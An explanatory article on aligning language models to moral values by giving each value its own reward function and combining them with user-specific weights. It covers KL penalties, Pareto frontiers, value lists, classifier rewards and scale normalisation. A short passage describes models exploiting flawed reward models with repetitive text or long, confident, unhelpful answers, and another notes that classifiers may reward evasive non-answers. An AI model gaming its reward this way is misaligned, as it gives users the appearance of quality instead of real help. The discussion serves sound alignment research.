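# Moral values as separate reward functions, and how to choose the weights that combine them

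## The setup: one reward function for each moral value

Developers of chat assistants first train a language model on a large body of text, then train it further to give responses that score well on some measure of quality. That measure is usually a single number per response, which combines accuracy, tone, caution and the moral outlook of whoever supplied the ratings. A different approach gives each moral value (care, fairness, loyalty and so on) its own scoring function, then combines the scores into one number using weights meant to represent the priorities of a person or group. Training with the same scoring functions but different weights should produce a model that follows a different morality.

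Separate reward functions let people see what went into a decision. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that breaks a vase. If the robot works from one overall score, its owner can learn only that swerving would have lowered the score by 3.451 points. With a score for each objective, the owner can see that swerving would have spared the vase but raised the chance of running into the dog by 0.5%, and can then dispute either the estimate or the priority. Separate reward functions also give developers control over how a model behaves. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) broke the constitution that the company Anthropic wrote for its Claude models into 329 separately scored criteria and trained three other models on a weighted sum of such scores. Changing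 only the weights on liberal and conservative argument shifted the trained models' political lean.

### An example with three responses

Suppose a user asks an assistant for advice. The user's father is ill, and he has asked the user to keep his drinking secret from the user's sister, who leaves her children with him. The user's message is the *prompt*, and the assistant's reply is the *response*. In response A, the assistant advises telling the sister; in response B, keeping the secret; and in response C, giving the father until Friday to tell her himself.

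A *reward function* takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. When the number measures how well the response accords with one moral value, the function is a *value reward*. Here are illustrative scores from two value rewards, each running from 0 to 1:

| Response | Care | Loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| A: tell the sister | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B: keep the secret | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| C: give the father until Friday | 0.6 | 0.6 |

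A language model has no fixed answer to the prompt. It gives each possible response a probability, and a model regarded in this way, as a rule that leads from prompts to probabilities, is a *policy*. Say that before any moral training the policy gives A a probability of 10%, B 30% and C 60%. (A real model spreads its probability over countless wordings, so A, B and C stand for three families of responses.)

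### Raising a reward while staying close to the reference model

In the standard form of this training, the model responds to a prompt, the reward function scores the whole response, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more probable (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The reward function is usually a second model, which developers fit to human judgments about which responses are better. It therefore only approximates what people want, and a strong optimiser will find the places where the approximation is wrong. Lambert's examples include repeated text, sudden switches of language, and long, confident answers that score well without helping anybody.

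The usual protection is a penalty for moving away from the *reference model*, the model as it was before this training began. The developer looks for the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where x is the prompt, y a response and r the reward. The first term is the average reward of the responses the model gives. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another:

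$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The penalty for moving away from the reference model is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows quickly when the new model often gives responses that the reference model would almost never give. The developer chooses the number β, which sets how strong the penalty is.

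This problem has an exact solution, which *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising language models, derives in a few lines. At the optimum, the log of the ratio between new and old probability must equal r/β plus a constant that is the same for every response. Hence

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

with Z(x) chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. Each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward.

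When care is the only reward and β = 1, the penalty dominates. A rises from 10% to about 14%, and C, originally the most likely, stays above 60%. With β = 0.1, A rises to 77%, C falls to 23% and B drops to almost zero. The penalty therefore limits how far a flawed reward can move the model. It also preserves the reference model's moral leanings, which matters for anyone who wants the final model to reflect a particular person.

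### From one reward to a weighted sum

The idea of replacing the single reward with a vector comes from multi-objective reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning for tasks with competing aims, such as controlling traffic to keep delays short and throughput high. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) defines such a task as an ordinary decision problem in which every action yields a list of rewards, one for each objective.

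Dognin, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation*, apply this to morality. Their *reward vector* r = ⟨r₁, …, r_N⟩ contains one value reward for each of N moral values. A second list of N numbers, the *weights* w, turns the vector into a single *weighted reward*:

$$r^{\top} w = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_N r_N$$

J_w(π) is the average weighted reward that a policy π earns. The task is to find the policy with the highest J_w. In this first version of the problem, Dognin and colleagues assume the weights are "known before the optimization". They mention the KL penalty as an optional way to keep the model from exploiting errors in the rewards.

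Their second version starts from the observation that users differ. Each user has a *moral profile* c = [c₁, …, c_n], in which cᵢ is the degree to which the person adheres to the i-th value. Dognin and colleagues put c where w stood, so that the best policy becomes a function of the profile:

$$\pi^*(c) = \arg\max_{\pi} J_c(\pi)$$

Replacing w with c needs an argument, because w was a setting of the optimiser and c describes a person. The definition of c covers how much loyalty matters to the person, but the optimiser needs a rate of exchange between loyalty and care. Loyalty may occupy someone's thoughts and shape their friendships, and they may still give it up readily when a child is at risk.

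In principle, every new profile also requires a new round of training. Dognin and colleagues' system avoids this by training one model per value and using another model to merge their answers. *Contextual Value Alignment via Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion* (Wu, Bouneffouf and Hsu, 2026) extends this design.

In the example, let care have weight w and loyalty the rest, 1 − w. The weighted rewards are:

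- A: 0.9w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.7w
- B: 0.2w + 0.9(1 − w) = 0.9 − 0.7w
- C: 0.6w + 0.6(1 − w) = 0.6

A beats C when 0.7w is greater than 0.4, so w must be above 4/7, or about 0.57. B beats C when 0.7w is less than 0.3, so w must be below 3/7, or about 0.43. C wins between those two thresholds. Someone who weighs the two values equally therefore gets C, the Friday deadline, which scores 0.60, while A and B each score 0.55.

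A response "wins" here if it has the highest weighted reward. In the limit as β goes to zero, the model would always give that response. With a penalty, it can give another response more often. At w = 0.7, the weighted rewards are 0.69 for A (tell the sister), 0.60 for C (wait until Friday) and 0.41 for B. But with β = 0.1 and the reference probabilities above, the best policy gives A only 28% of the time and C 67%.

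### The Pareto frontier

A model's *value level* for a given value is the average reward its responses get from that value's reward function, before any weights are applied. *VC-Soup* (2026), a paper on aligning models with several values at once, measures performance on each value this way. A model that always gives response A has value levels of 0.9 for care and 0.2 for loyalty.

Some combinations of value levels can be improved on both values at once. A model that gives A half the time and B half the time averages 0.55 on both values, while one that always gives C has 0.6 on both. If more care and more loyalty are both better, the second model is preferable, whichever value matters more. The *Pareto frontier* consists of the combinations where raising one value level means lowering another. In the example, it is made up of two straight lines, one from B to C and one from C to A. Points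 along each line belong to models that mix the two responses at its ends.

Weights and frontier fit together because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. If Jᵢ(π) is the level of value i, then

$$J_w(\pi) = w_1 J_1(\pi) + \dots + w_N J_N(\pi)$$

If all weights are positive and a policy maximises this sum, no other policy can have a higher level on one value and at least equal levels on the rest, because its sum would be larger. So without a penalty, maximising a weighted reward always leads to the frontier, and the weights determine where on it the model ends up. A penalty keeps the model slightly inside the frontier. The policy from the last calculation has a care level of 0.66 and a loyalty level of 0.50, while a policy on the frontier with the same care level would have a loyalty level of 0.52.

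The position on the frontier does not change in proportion to the weights. In the unpenalised example, raising the care weight from 0.60 to 0.95 changes nothing because A scores highest throughout, but raising it from 0.56 to 0.58 replaces C with A. Hayes and colleagues warn engineers that doubling the weight on a power plant's output does not necessarily double the output.

A weighted sum can also rule out a response that people have good reason to want. Suppose C scores 0.5 on both values instead of 0.6. Neither A nor B is better than C on both values, yet C loses at every weight because at least one of them always has a weighted score of 0.55 or more. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mine owner who would like to dig at a site with some of each of two minerals, although at any pair of prices one of the specialised sites yields more money. The standard reply is that tossing a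 coin between A and B gives an average of 0.55 on both values, which beats 0.5. An average is fine for minerals, but a family that asks once gets either full disclosure or full secrecy, so the average doesn't help them. Hayes and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, where patients would probably object to a random choice of drug.

### What the setup leaves open

These formulas don't determine the weights. In the experiments of Dognin and colleagues, the dataset supplies the profiles. Gaebler and colleagues fit their starting weights to the rankings of an AI judge and then change some by hand, and they state that their framework does not determine which priorities a model should reflect. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) says the choice of weights strongly affects the result and is often subjective. If nobody makes the choice deliberately, the engineer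 ends up making it, and Hayes and colleagues think the engineer is the wrong person to do so. Roijers and colleagues point out that asking users to state weights requires them to judge hypothetical trade-offs, which people find much harder than picking from a set of real alternatives.

Even a user with firm priorities would need to know what the weights multiply. Roijers and colleagues define a weight as how much one unit of an objective adds to the total. For the mine owner, it is a price per kilo, but care has no comparable unit. Dognin and colleagues use probabilities from trained classifiers as their value rewards, so a score of 0.9 for care means that the classifier assigns a 90% probability to the response being acceptable on that value, not that the response is very caring. A weight on that score sets how much the classifier's confidence adds to the total, and few people have a view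 about how much it should add.

The overall size of the weights matters too, because under a KL penalty, tripling every weight has the same effect as dividing β by three. A person with a profile of 0.9 for both care and loyalty has the same priorities as a person with 0.3 for both, but training would push the first person's model much further from the reference model. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) requires each person's weights to sum to 1, but Dognin and colleagues state no such condition for the profile.

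Adding the values together is also an assumption. A judgment is *additive* if it equals a sum of separate contributions, one from each value, so that a gain of 0.1 in loyalty adds the same amount whether care is at 0.9 or 0.1. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues are unusually open about assuming a linear combination, following other work in the field. They call the resulting framework "welfarist utilitarian", with values as different sources of good. A weighted sum is convenient because it turns many rewards into one, so ordinary training methods apply. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, agree that it is simple to implement but say it may fail to capture the behaviour people intended. It may fail in this way for a user who believes that a promise to one's father matters a great deal, but not at all once children are in danger.

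## Choosing the values and building a reward function for each

The example of the father's secret came with two values and a table of scores. In practice, a developer has to choose the values and build a function that scores responses on each. Both steps limit what the weights can do, because a developer cannot weight a value that was left out, and a weight on loyalty achieves little if the loyalty reward measures something else.

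### Short and long lists of values

Most of this work takes its list of values from moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph introduced in 2004 to explain how moralities can differ so much and still share a few basic concerns. The theory began with five foundations: care (protecting others from suffering), fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and sanctity, also called purity (avoiding contamination of the body or spirit). Dognin and colleagues use these five, as do Wu and colleagues, who considered adding liberty but left it out because researchers are still discussing whether it is a separate foundation.

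If liberty is left out, some moral rules have no reward function. In *The Moral Integrity Corpus*, a dataset of chatbot replies with moral annotations, Ziems, Yu and colleagues (2022) discuss a chatbot that claims to smoke marijuana illegally because it helps with anxiety. They assign one rule that supports the reply, that trying recreational drugs is okay, to liberty alone. None of the other five foundations covers it, so a user who cares about that rule has no weight to raise for it.

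A short list can also put two values under one name. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) revised the standard questionnaire for measuring the foundations, using data from 25 populations. The new version, the MFQ-2, replaces fairness with equality (equal treatment and equal shares) and proportionality (rewards and punishments that match effort, merit or guilt). A person can want both less inequality and rewards for merit, so the two values are not opposite ends of one scale.

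Suppose two colleagues share a bonus and one of them did most of the work. An even split might score 0.9 for equality and 0.2 for proportionality, and a split by contribution might score the reverse. A single fairness reward, built from the labels of people who disagree about which split is fair, might give each 0.55. The weight on fairness, however large, then has no effect on the choice between them. Two people who both call fairness their highest value get the same answer, although they want opposite ones. They may also differ in their politics. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* (Musa, Müller and Hopp, 2026), a plan for a survey of about 1,200 people, predicts that equality will appeal more to liberals and proportionality more to conservatives.

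The refined version of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values lists 19 values. They cover what motivates people in general, including achievement, power and pleasure as well as benevolence, so a weight on achievement describes a person's ambitions more than their morality. Schwartz arranged the values in a circle in which neighbours share a motivation, so some overlap is by design. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026), a system for measuring and steering the values that models express, combines Schwartz's values with a list of rights, the moral foundations, and the duties proposed by the philosopher W. D. Ross. One of those duties is fidelity, which arguably fits a promise to one's father better than loyalty does.

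A much longer list comes from what people write when they judge one another. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly, with 51,776 judgments and the reasons for them. A language model extracted 3,783 value expressions from the reasons that people and AI models gave, many of them as specific as "emotional well-being of Michael". The researchers grouped these by meaning into 73 clusters, which five annotators merged and cleaned up into 60 values. Autonomy and honesty are among the values people mention most, and neither is a moral foundation. A developer who works from the foundations therefore has no reward for honesty towards the sister, which seems an obvious consideration in the father's case.

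The sixty values don't separate cleanly. The best clustering had a silhouette score of 0.09, on a scale from −1 to 1 that compares how close items are to their own cluster with how close they are to the nearest other cluster. Care, compassion and well-being remain three separate values even after the clean-up. Together they make up 10.6% of the values people mention, but autonomy heads the list with 5.5% because it is counted as a single value.

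A list of sixty values also leaves little data for each one. The ten most common values account for 35.2% of human mentions, so the other fifty average 1.3% each. Using an AI model to write extra examples may not help much, because ten values made up 81.6% of the mentions by models in the study. Each user would also need 59 independent weights, compared with four for a list of five values. For most purposes, the six values of the revised questionnaire are probably a better starting point than the sixty, with honesty or liberty added where users' disagreements depend on them.

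### A classifier trained on moral judgments

Dognin and colleagues build their value rewards from a dataset of everyday moral judgments introduced in *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020). Forbes, Hwang and colleagues took 104,000 one-sentence situations from advice columns, Reddit forums and short stories, and asked crowd workers to write the rules of thumb that each one brought to mind. For "Punching a friend who stole from me", the rules include that it is unacceptable to injure a person and that it is bad to betray a friend. Workers also marked which moral foundations each rule involves, identified the action it judges, and rated that action on a scale from bad to good.

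Dognin and colleagues turn these ratings into rewards as follows:

1. They split the ratings into two classes, with 0 for negative and 1 for neutral or positive.
2. For each value, they train a classifier to tell the two classes apart.
3. They apply the classifier to a model's response. The value reward is the probability of class 1:

$$r_i(x,y) = P_i(\text{neutral or positive} \mid x, y)$$

*TrustGPT* (2023), a benchmark that uses the same dataset, lists examples of actions that workers judged "okay", such as "Needing space from family" and "Not caring for Christmas". The split gives these neutral actions the same label as being compassionate.

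Dognin and colleagues then took Open Assistant, a chat model with 12 billion parameters, and trained five copies of it, each on one value reward. They measured the average reward on 5,000 questions that they had kept out of training:

| Value | Before training | After training on that value |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 91.6% | 98.8% |
| Fairness | 85.2% | 92.4% |
| Sanctity | 78.4% | 93.1% |
| Care | 74.7% | 96.7% |
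| Loyalty | 74.4% | 98.2% |

These are large gains, but the same classifiers supplied the training signal and the final scores. The table therefore shows that training can raise a classifier's output, which is weaker evidence than a human panel finding the answers more loyal. It also gives each copy's score only on the value it was trained on. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation* that training for helpfulness can badly hurt harmlessness, so the copy trained on loyalty may have become worse on care.

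A chat model with no special training in respect for authority started with a score of 91.6% on it. A lack of moral content in the questions can't fully explain this, because they come from the Moral Integrity Corpus, which Ziems and colleagues had filtered for such content. The model may have been respectful, but an answer that avoids the subject of authority also violates nothing, and a classifier with only two classes may count it as respectful. Similarly, when the loyalty score rises from 74% to 98%, the new answers could be more loyal, or they could avoid more of the topics on which an answer might be disloyal.

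In the father's case, this can give almost every user the same empty answer, whatever their priorities. A fourth option, D, could be "Family situations like this are hard, and only you can know what feels right." It betrays nobody and endangers nobody directly, so a classifier of this type might give it 0.85 for both care and loyalty. D then scores higher than the Friday deadline at every weight. It also scores higher than telling the sister unless the weight on care is above 0.93, and higher than keeping the secret unless the weight on loyalty is above 0.93.

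A reward that runs from −1 (violates the value) through 0 (neither) to 1 (promotes it) avoids this problem. Converting the original scores to that scale gives A 0.8 for care and −0.6 for loyalty, B −0.6 for care and 0.8 for loyalty, and C 0.2 for both. D gets 0 for both, so C, the Friday deadline, now beats it at every weight. A developer can check for the problem by scoring a batch of evasive answers and seeing whether they rank near the top. Some people only want an assistant to avoid violating a value. For example, someone may want it never to mock what others hold sacred, but not want it to promote sacredness.

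The Moral Integrity Corpus has the labels for such a reward. Its annotators wrote a rule for each chatbot reply, then recorded whether the reply agrees with the rule, disagrees or does neither, and which foundations the rule involves. Ziems and colleagues trained classifiers on both sets of labels and measured them by F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases the classifier finds. For agreement with the rule, the classifiers reached 76.0. For the foundations, the best classifier scored 75.3 on care, 62.7 on loyalty and only 40.8 on sanctity, which is rare in the data. Human annotators scored higher than the classifier on agreement (82.9) but lower on every foundation, with 57.3 for care and 30.8 for sanctity. So people can tell fairly reliably whether a reply follows a rule, but they often disagree about which value the rule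 belongs to.

Social Chemistry's labels can mix values together, because workers attached the moral foundations to the rule but gave the action a single rating. For example, suppose the action is revealing a friend's secret to protect a child, and the rule involves both care and loyalty. Most workers would probably rate the action good. If that rating trains both classifiers, as Dognin and colleagues' description suggests, the loyalty classifier learns that revealing the secret is acceptable in terms of loyalty. The loyalty score then already includes a tradeoff between loyalty and care, which was supposed to be set by the weights.

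The classifiers are also trained on short descriptions of actions but must score whole answers in a conversation, where an answer can be harmless on its own but wrong as a reply to a particular question. Ziems and colleagues tried a similar transfer with models that write rules of thumb. Human judges rated the relevance of the rules at 3.68 out of 5 when the model was trained on Social Chemistry, and at 4.03 when it was trained on conversations.

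Wu and colleagues use one classifier that returns five scores. They trained it on answers written by the Moral Integrity Corpus annotators, with the foundations as labels, so its loyalty score estimates whether a text involves loyalty. The annotators had instructions to write answers that followed their own rule or stayed neutral, so the classifier had few examples of violations to learn from. It may well give a high loyalty score to a response that argues against loyalty.

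### Learning a reward from comparisons on one value

A developer can also ask people to compare two responses on a single value, for example by asking which is more loyal. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues build all their value rewards from such comparisons. They compare sequences of actions in a simulated world, but their definitions also apply to responses.

For a value i, write y ≼ᵢ y′ if response y′ is at least as well aligned with the value as y. The relation ranks all the responses and allows ties. A *grounding* is a set of such rankings, one for each value. It settles what "loyal" or "caring" means in a given setting and leaves open how much either matters. A reward vector implements the grounding if every value reward puts the responses in the right order:

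$$y \preccurlyeq_i y' \iff r_i(x,y) \le r_i(x,y')$$

To learn such a reward from people's answers, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability:

$$P(y' \text{ beats } y \text{ on value } i) = \frac{e^{\,r_i(x,y')}}{e^{\,r_i(x,y)} + e^{\,r_i(x,y')}}$$

Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities match the answers. If 90% of people say that keeping the father's secret is more loyal than telling the sister, the two loyalty scores must differ by ln 9, or about 2.2. Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, so the scores have no natural zero and need rescaling before anyone combines them.

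*Coherence* measures how well one shared ranking represents what individual people mean by a value. For each person j in a group J, let dⱼ be the share of pairs that the person orders differently from the shared ranking. Then

$$\text{coherence}_i = 1 - \frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{j \in J} d_j$$

Suppose the loyalty reward ranks keeping the secret first, the Friday deadline second and telling the sister last. Eight out of ten people agree with this ranking on all three pairs. The other two think the deadline is more loyal than keeping the secret, because a loyal child wouldn't let the father continue like this. They disagree with the ranking on one pair out of three, so coherence is 1 − (2/10)(1/3), or about 0.93.

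An average coherence of 0.90 could mean that everyone disputes one comparison in ten, which is probably noise, or that one person in ten reverses every comparison. Such a person means something else by loyalty, and changing the weights won't help because they need a different loyalty reward. Checking coherence for each person as well as for each value is therefore useful.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested their method, which also groups agents with similar weights, on simulated agents. In a firefighting world, coherence reached 0.97 for professionalism and 0.95 for proximity, their name for saving lives at all costs. In a driving world, it reached 0.89 for achievement, 0.88 for safety and 0.75 for comfort. An existing algorithm that doesn't aim for coherence reached only 0.75 for safety. All the agents in each world shared the same true meaning for each value, so these shortfalls reflect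 errors in learning. Disagreement among real people about what the values mean would lower coherence further.

People may disagree a lot about what a value means. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that a society nearly agrees on what its values mean, and give medicine as an example, but surveys of the moral foundations cast some doubt on this. Musa and colleagues report that the original questionnaire's internal consistency, a measure of whether answers to questions on the same value rise and fall together, was as low as 0.24 for loyalty. The usual minimum is 0.70. Some recent results suggest that loyalty to one's group and loyalty to one's country are separate. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of such instruments, reports that the five-value statistical model failed to converge on data from 27 countries. A badly worded questionnaire can produce results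 like these even when people agree on the values, and the MFQ-2 has done better, but the results are still a reason to check for near-consensus rather than assume it.

It also matters who supplies the judgments. Forbes and colleagues restricted their dataset to the norms of English-speaking North America. Ziems and colleagues used 186 annotators in the United States. A quarter of them leaned conservative, and the liberal ones emphasized care and fairness more than the other foundations. Any reward function for loyalty, authority or sanctity built from that dataset therefore depends mainly on the judgments of people who care less about those values.

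For text, Kim and colleagues had language models make the comparisons. They took 10,000 texts per value, showed a model two at a time with a definition of the value, and asked it to rank them. They then used the rankings to fit a score for each text on each value, scaled from −10 to 10. They also asked several models to rate texts directly on the same scale. With direct ratings, the models disagreed about whether a text supported or opposed the value in 48% of cases. With comparisons, this fell to 29%, and agreement with human labels on which of two texts ranks higher rose from 77.4% to 84.2%. Comparisons are the better method here, although 29% is still a lot of disagreement about whether a text supports or opposes a value.

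### Components without names

A developer who only wants to predict people's choices doesn't need to name any values. They can collect people's overall choices between responses and use training to find a few numerical components, with weights for each person, that reproduce those choices. These components can capture anything on which people differ, including concerns that no list of values contains. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs more data for each new user than methods that describe users by learned coordinates.

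The trouble is that such components have no fixed meaning. Take a person with a weight of 0.7 on care and 0.3 on loyalty. Let s be the sum of the two scores and d the care score minus the loyalty score. For every response,

$$0.7 \cdot \text{care} + 0.3 \cdot \text{loyalty} = 0.5\,s + 0.2\,d$$

Telling the sister scores 0.69 either way. We can't tell from the person's choices which description is right, and infinitely many other descriptions fit them equally well. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. We therefore can't infer from a weight of 0.2 on d how much this person cares about loyalty. Asking people to compare responses on one value at a time removes most of the ambiguity, because the loyalty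 component then has to rank responses the way people do when asked about loyalty alone.

### Counting a concern twice

Names bring a risk of their own, which is that two of them may stand for the same thing. Suppose a developer adds a compassion reward to the father's example, and it gives exactly the same scores as care. A user who regards all the values as equally important now has a weight of 1/3 on each of care, compassion and loyalty:

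- A (tell the sister): (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2)/3 = 0.67
- B (keep the secret): (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.9)/3 = 0.43
- C (wait until Friday): (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 = 0.60

When the list had only care and loyalty, the assistant advised the same even-handed user to set the Friday deadline. Now it advises telling the sister, because care in effect has a weight of 2/3. The user's morality is the same, but the list has more words for one part of it. Splitting a value has this effect even when the split is well founded. With equal weights, fairness has 20% of the total on the original list of five foundations, while equality and proportionality together have 33% on the revised list.

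Double counting causes harm when people state a weight for each named value, or when a developer takes the weights from a survey. If the weights are fitted to a person's choices, the weights for care and compassion add up to the right total and the predictions are fine, but the split between the two is arbitrary.

To check whether two rewards, such as those for care and compassion, measure the same value, a developer can score many responses and see whether the rewards rise and fall together. A high correlation suggests that they do but doesn't prove it, because distinct values can go together in the situations tested. In the companion article by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, simulated drivers choose routes through a road network modelled on Shanghai's, and correlations between the values make the drivers' weights harder to learn. A better test is to look for pairs of responses where people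 say that one is more caring and the other more compassionate. If nobody can find any, the developer should merge the two rewards. If people can find such pairs and the rewards still move together, the rewards are failing to distinguish the two values.

### Values that have no bearing on the prompt

The sanctity reward returns a number even when a user asks for a pasta recipe. This does no harm if the number is the same for every recipe, because a constant cancels out of the formula for the best policy. But if two equally good recipes score 0.81 and 0.74, a weight of 0.3 on sanctity makes their weighted rewards differ by 0.021. At β = 0.1, that difference raises the odds of the first recipe over the second by 23%. The effect of this noise grows with the weight on sanctity.

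Training classifiers on moral datasets does little to prevent this problem, because the datasets contain few prompts of this kind. For the Moral Integrity Corpus, Ziems and colleagues kept only questions and replies that contained moral vocabulary. A developer can measure the problem by scoring answers to ordinary requests, where the spread of each value reward should be close to zero. One remedy is to set the neutral point of the value reward at 0 and multiply the reward by the estimated probability that the value is relevant. The corpus can provide training data for this estimate, because its annotators could mark a rule as involving no moral foundation. For sanctity, though, an F1 of 40.8 means that the estimate would often be wrong.

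### Moral value mixed with other kinds of good

Developers usually build reward functions on top of language models, and some of these models confuse different senses of "good". Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, wrote 17 sentences about actions that range from very immoral to very moral, and made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05. The correlation was 0.46 for the model Qwen2.5 7B and 0.40 for Gemma 3 27B. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to a well-formed sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water.

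The closed models in the study judged grammar separately from morality, but some models' price ratings correlated with morality. Cho and colleagues placed watches and other objects in the background of the same actions and asked the models how valuable the objects were. GPT-5.4 nano's answers had a correlation of 0.46 with the morality of the action. The moral content seems to be a cause of the distortion, because reversing the moral component of Qwen2.5 7B's internal activity raised the correlation between its price ratings and real prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55.

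The influence ran mostly from morality to the other ratings. The models' moral ratings hardly depended on grammar or price and stayed close to human ones, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.99. This supports using the models for moral value rewards, but it is a problem for the other rewards in the sum. If a developer adds a reward for writing quality, and the underlying model gives well-written text about wrongdoing a lower score, the total counts moral approval twice.

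Cho and colleagues treat morality as one scale, so their results don't show whether models also confuse care with loyalty. Each action in Social Chemistry has a single rating, which is some reason to suspect that they do. A developer can check using cases like the father's, where people agree that one response is more caring and another more loyal. If the care and loyalty rewards favour the same response in most such cases, they are probably measuring general approval, and changing the weights will have little effect on what the model does.

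## Putting the rewards on a common scale and asking a person for weights

Two value rewards can each rank responses correctly, yet their sum can be meaningless if their scales differ. The care reward may be a probability between 0 and 1, while the loyalty reward comes from the method of Kim and colleagues and runs from −10 to 10. With equal weights, the total would then depend almost entirely on loyalty. A developer therefore has to decide what a point on each scale means, and whoever supplies the weights has to answer a question about those points. Asking people how much a value matters to them mostly gives the wrong kind of answer, because that question isn't about points on the scales.

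### Weights as exchange rates

Suppose a change to a response costs some loyalty, adds some care, and leaves the weighted reward where it was. If the response loses Δ_L points of loyalty and gains Δ_C points of care, then

$$w_C\,\Delta_C = w_L\,\Delta_L \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{\Delta_C}{\Delta_L} = \frac{w_L}{w_C}$$

The ratio of the weights is an exchange rate that gives the number of points of care needed to make up for one lost point of loyalty. With weights of 0.7 on care and 0.3 on loyalty, that number is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value trade-off the same way, as the gain on one objective that compensates for a loss on another.

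A price per kilo is a thousand times the price per gram, and weights depend on units in the same way. For any positive number k,

$$\frac{w_i}{k}\,(k\,r_i) = w_i\,r_i$$

so every response keeps its weighted reward, and the best policy stays the same. A weight of 0.5 on loyalty therefore has no meaning until we know the scale of the loyalty reward.

In the father's case, equal weights favour C, the Friday deadline, which scores 0.60, while A (tell the sister) and B (keep the secret) each score 0.55. If the developer replaces the loyalty classifier with one that ranks responses identically but gives each one half the score, the same equal weights give A 0.50, C 0.45 and B 0.325. The assistant then advises telling the sister, although the user's morality hasn't changed and neither classifier has made a mistake.

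To restore the original advice, the developer has to double the weight on loyalty relative to care, which gives 1/3 for care and 2/3 for loyalty if the weights must sum to 1. C then leads again, with 0.40 against 0.37 for each of the other two. All the totals are a third smaller than before, so β must also fall by a third to keep the policy exactly the same.

### What the common scalings assume

Developers can use a formula to put the rewards on a common scale. The simplest choice is to leave classifier probabilities as they are, since they all run from 0 to 1. Another is to convert each probability p to a *logit*, the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Developers can also compare each reward with those of a reference set of responses. They can use a *standard score*, which is the number of standard deviations above or below the set's average, or a *quantile*, which is the share of the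 set that scores lower. Worst-to-best scaling gives the worst response in the set 0 and the best 1, with the rest in proportion.

The table below applies each of them to the father's case, using A, B and C as the reference set. It shows the range of care weights for which the Friday deadline wins, before and after halving every loyalty score.

| Scaling | C wins, original scores | C wins, loyalty halved |
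|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.43 to 0.57 | 0.27 to 0.40 |
| Logits | never (ties at 0.50) | 0.27 to 0.43 |
| Standard scores | 0.43 to 0.57 | 0.43 to 0.57 |
| Quantiles | never (ties at 0.50) | never (ties at 0.50) |
| Worst to best | 0.43 to 0.57 | 0.43 to 0.57 |

Standard scores, quantiles and worst-to-best scaling all undo the halving, which is a good reason to use one of them. When the rewards in the table are logits, however, C is exactly halfway between A and B on both values, so it ties at equal weights and loses at all others. A user who wants the Friday deadline therefore can't choose weights that make it win outright. Logits and quantiles change which responses can win because they stretch the scale unevenly, and weights can correct only for even stretching.

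Using raw probabilities assumes that 0.1 of extra confidence is worth the same anywhere on the scale. On logits, the step from 0.89 to 0.99 is about six times as large as the step from 0.5 to 0.6, so logits heavily reward near-certainty. The gaps between rewards learned with the Bradley–Terry model are also log-odds, so they measure how much people agree, which can differ from how much is at stake. Almost everyone would call a gift of $101 more generous than a gift of $100, so a model fitted to such comparisons could put a wide gap between their rewards.

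Standard scores treat one standard deviation of care as equal to one standard deviation of loyalty, and both standard deviations depend on the reference set. If the set consists of cooking questions, sanctity scores might have a standard deviation of 0.03. A meaningless gap between recipes that score 0.81 and 0.74 then becomes more than two standard deviations. Quantiles have a similar weakness, since moving above a tenth of the responses counts the same whether their scores are far apart or nearly identical.

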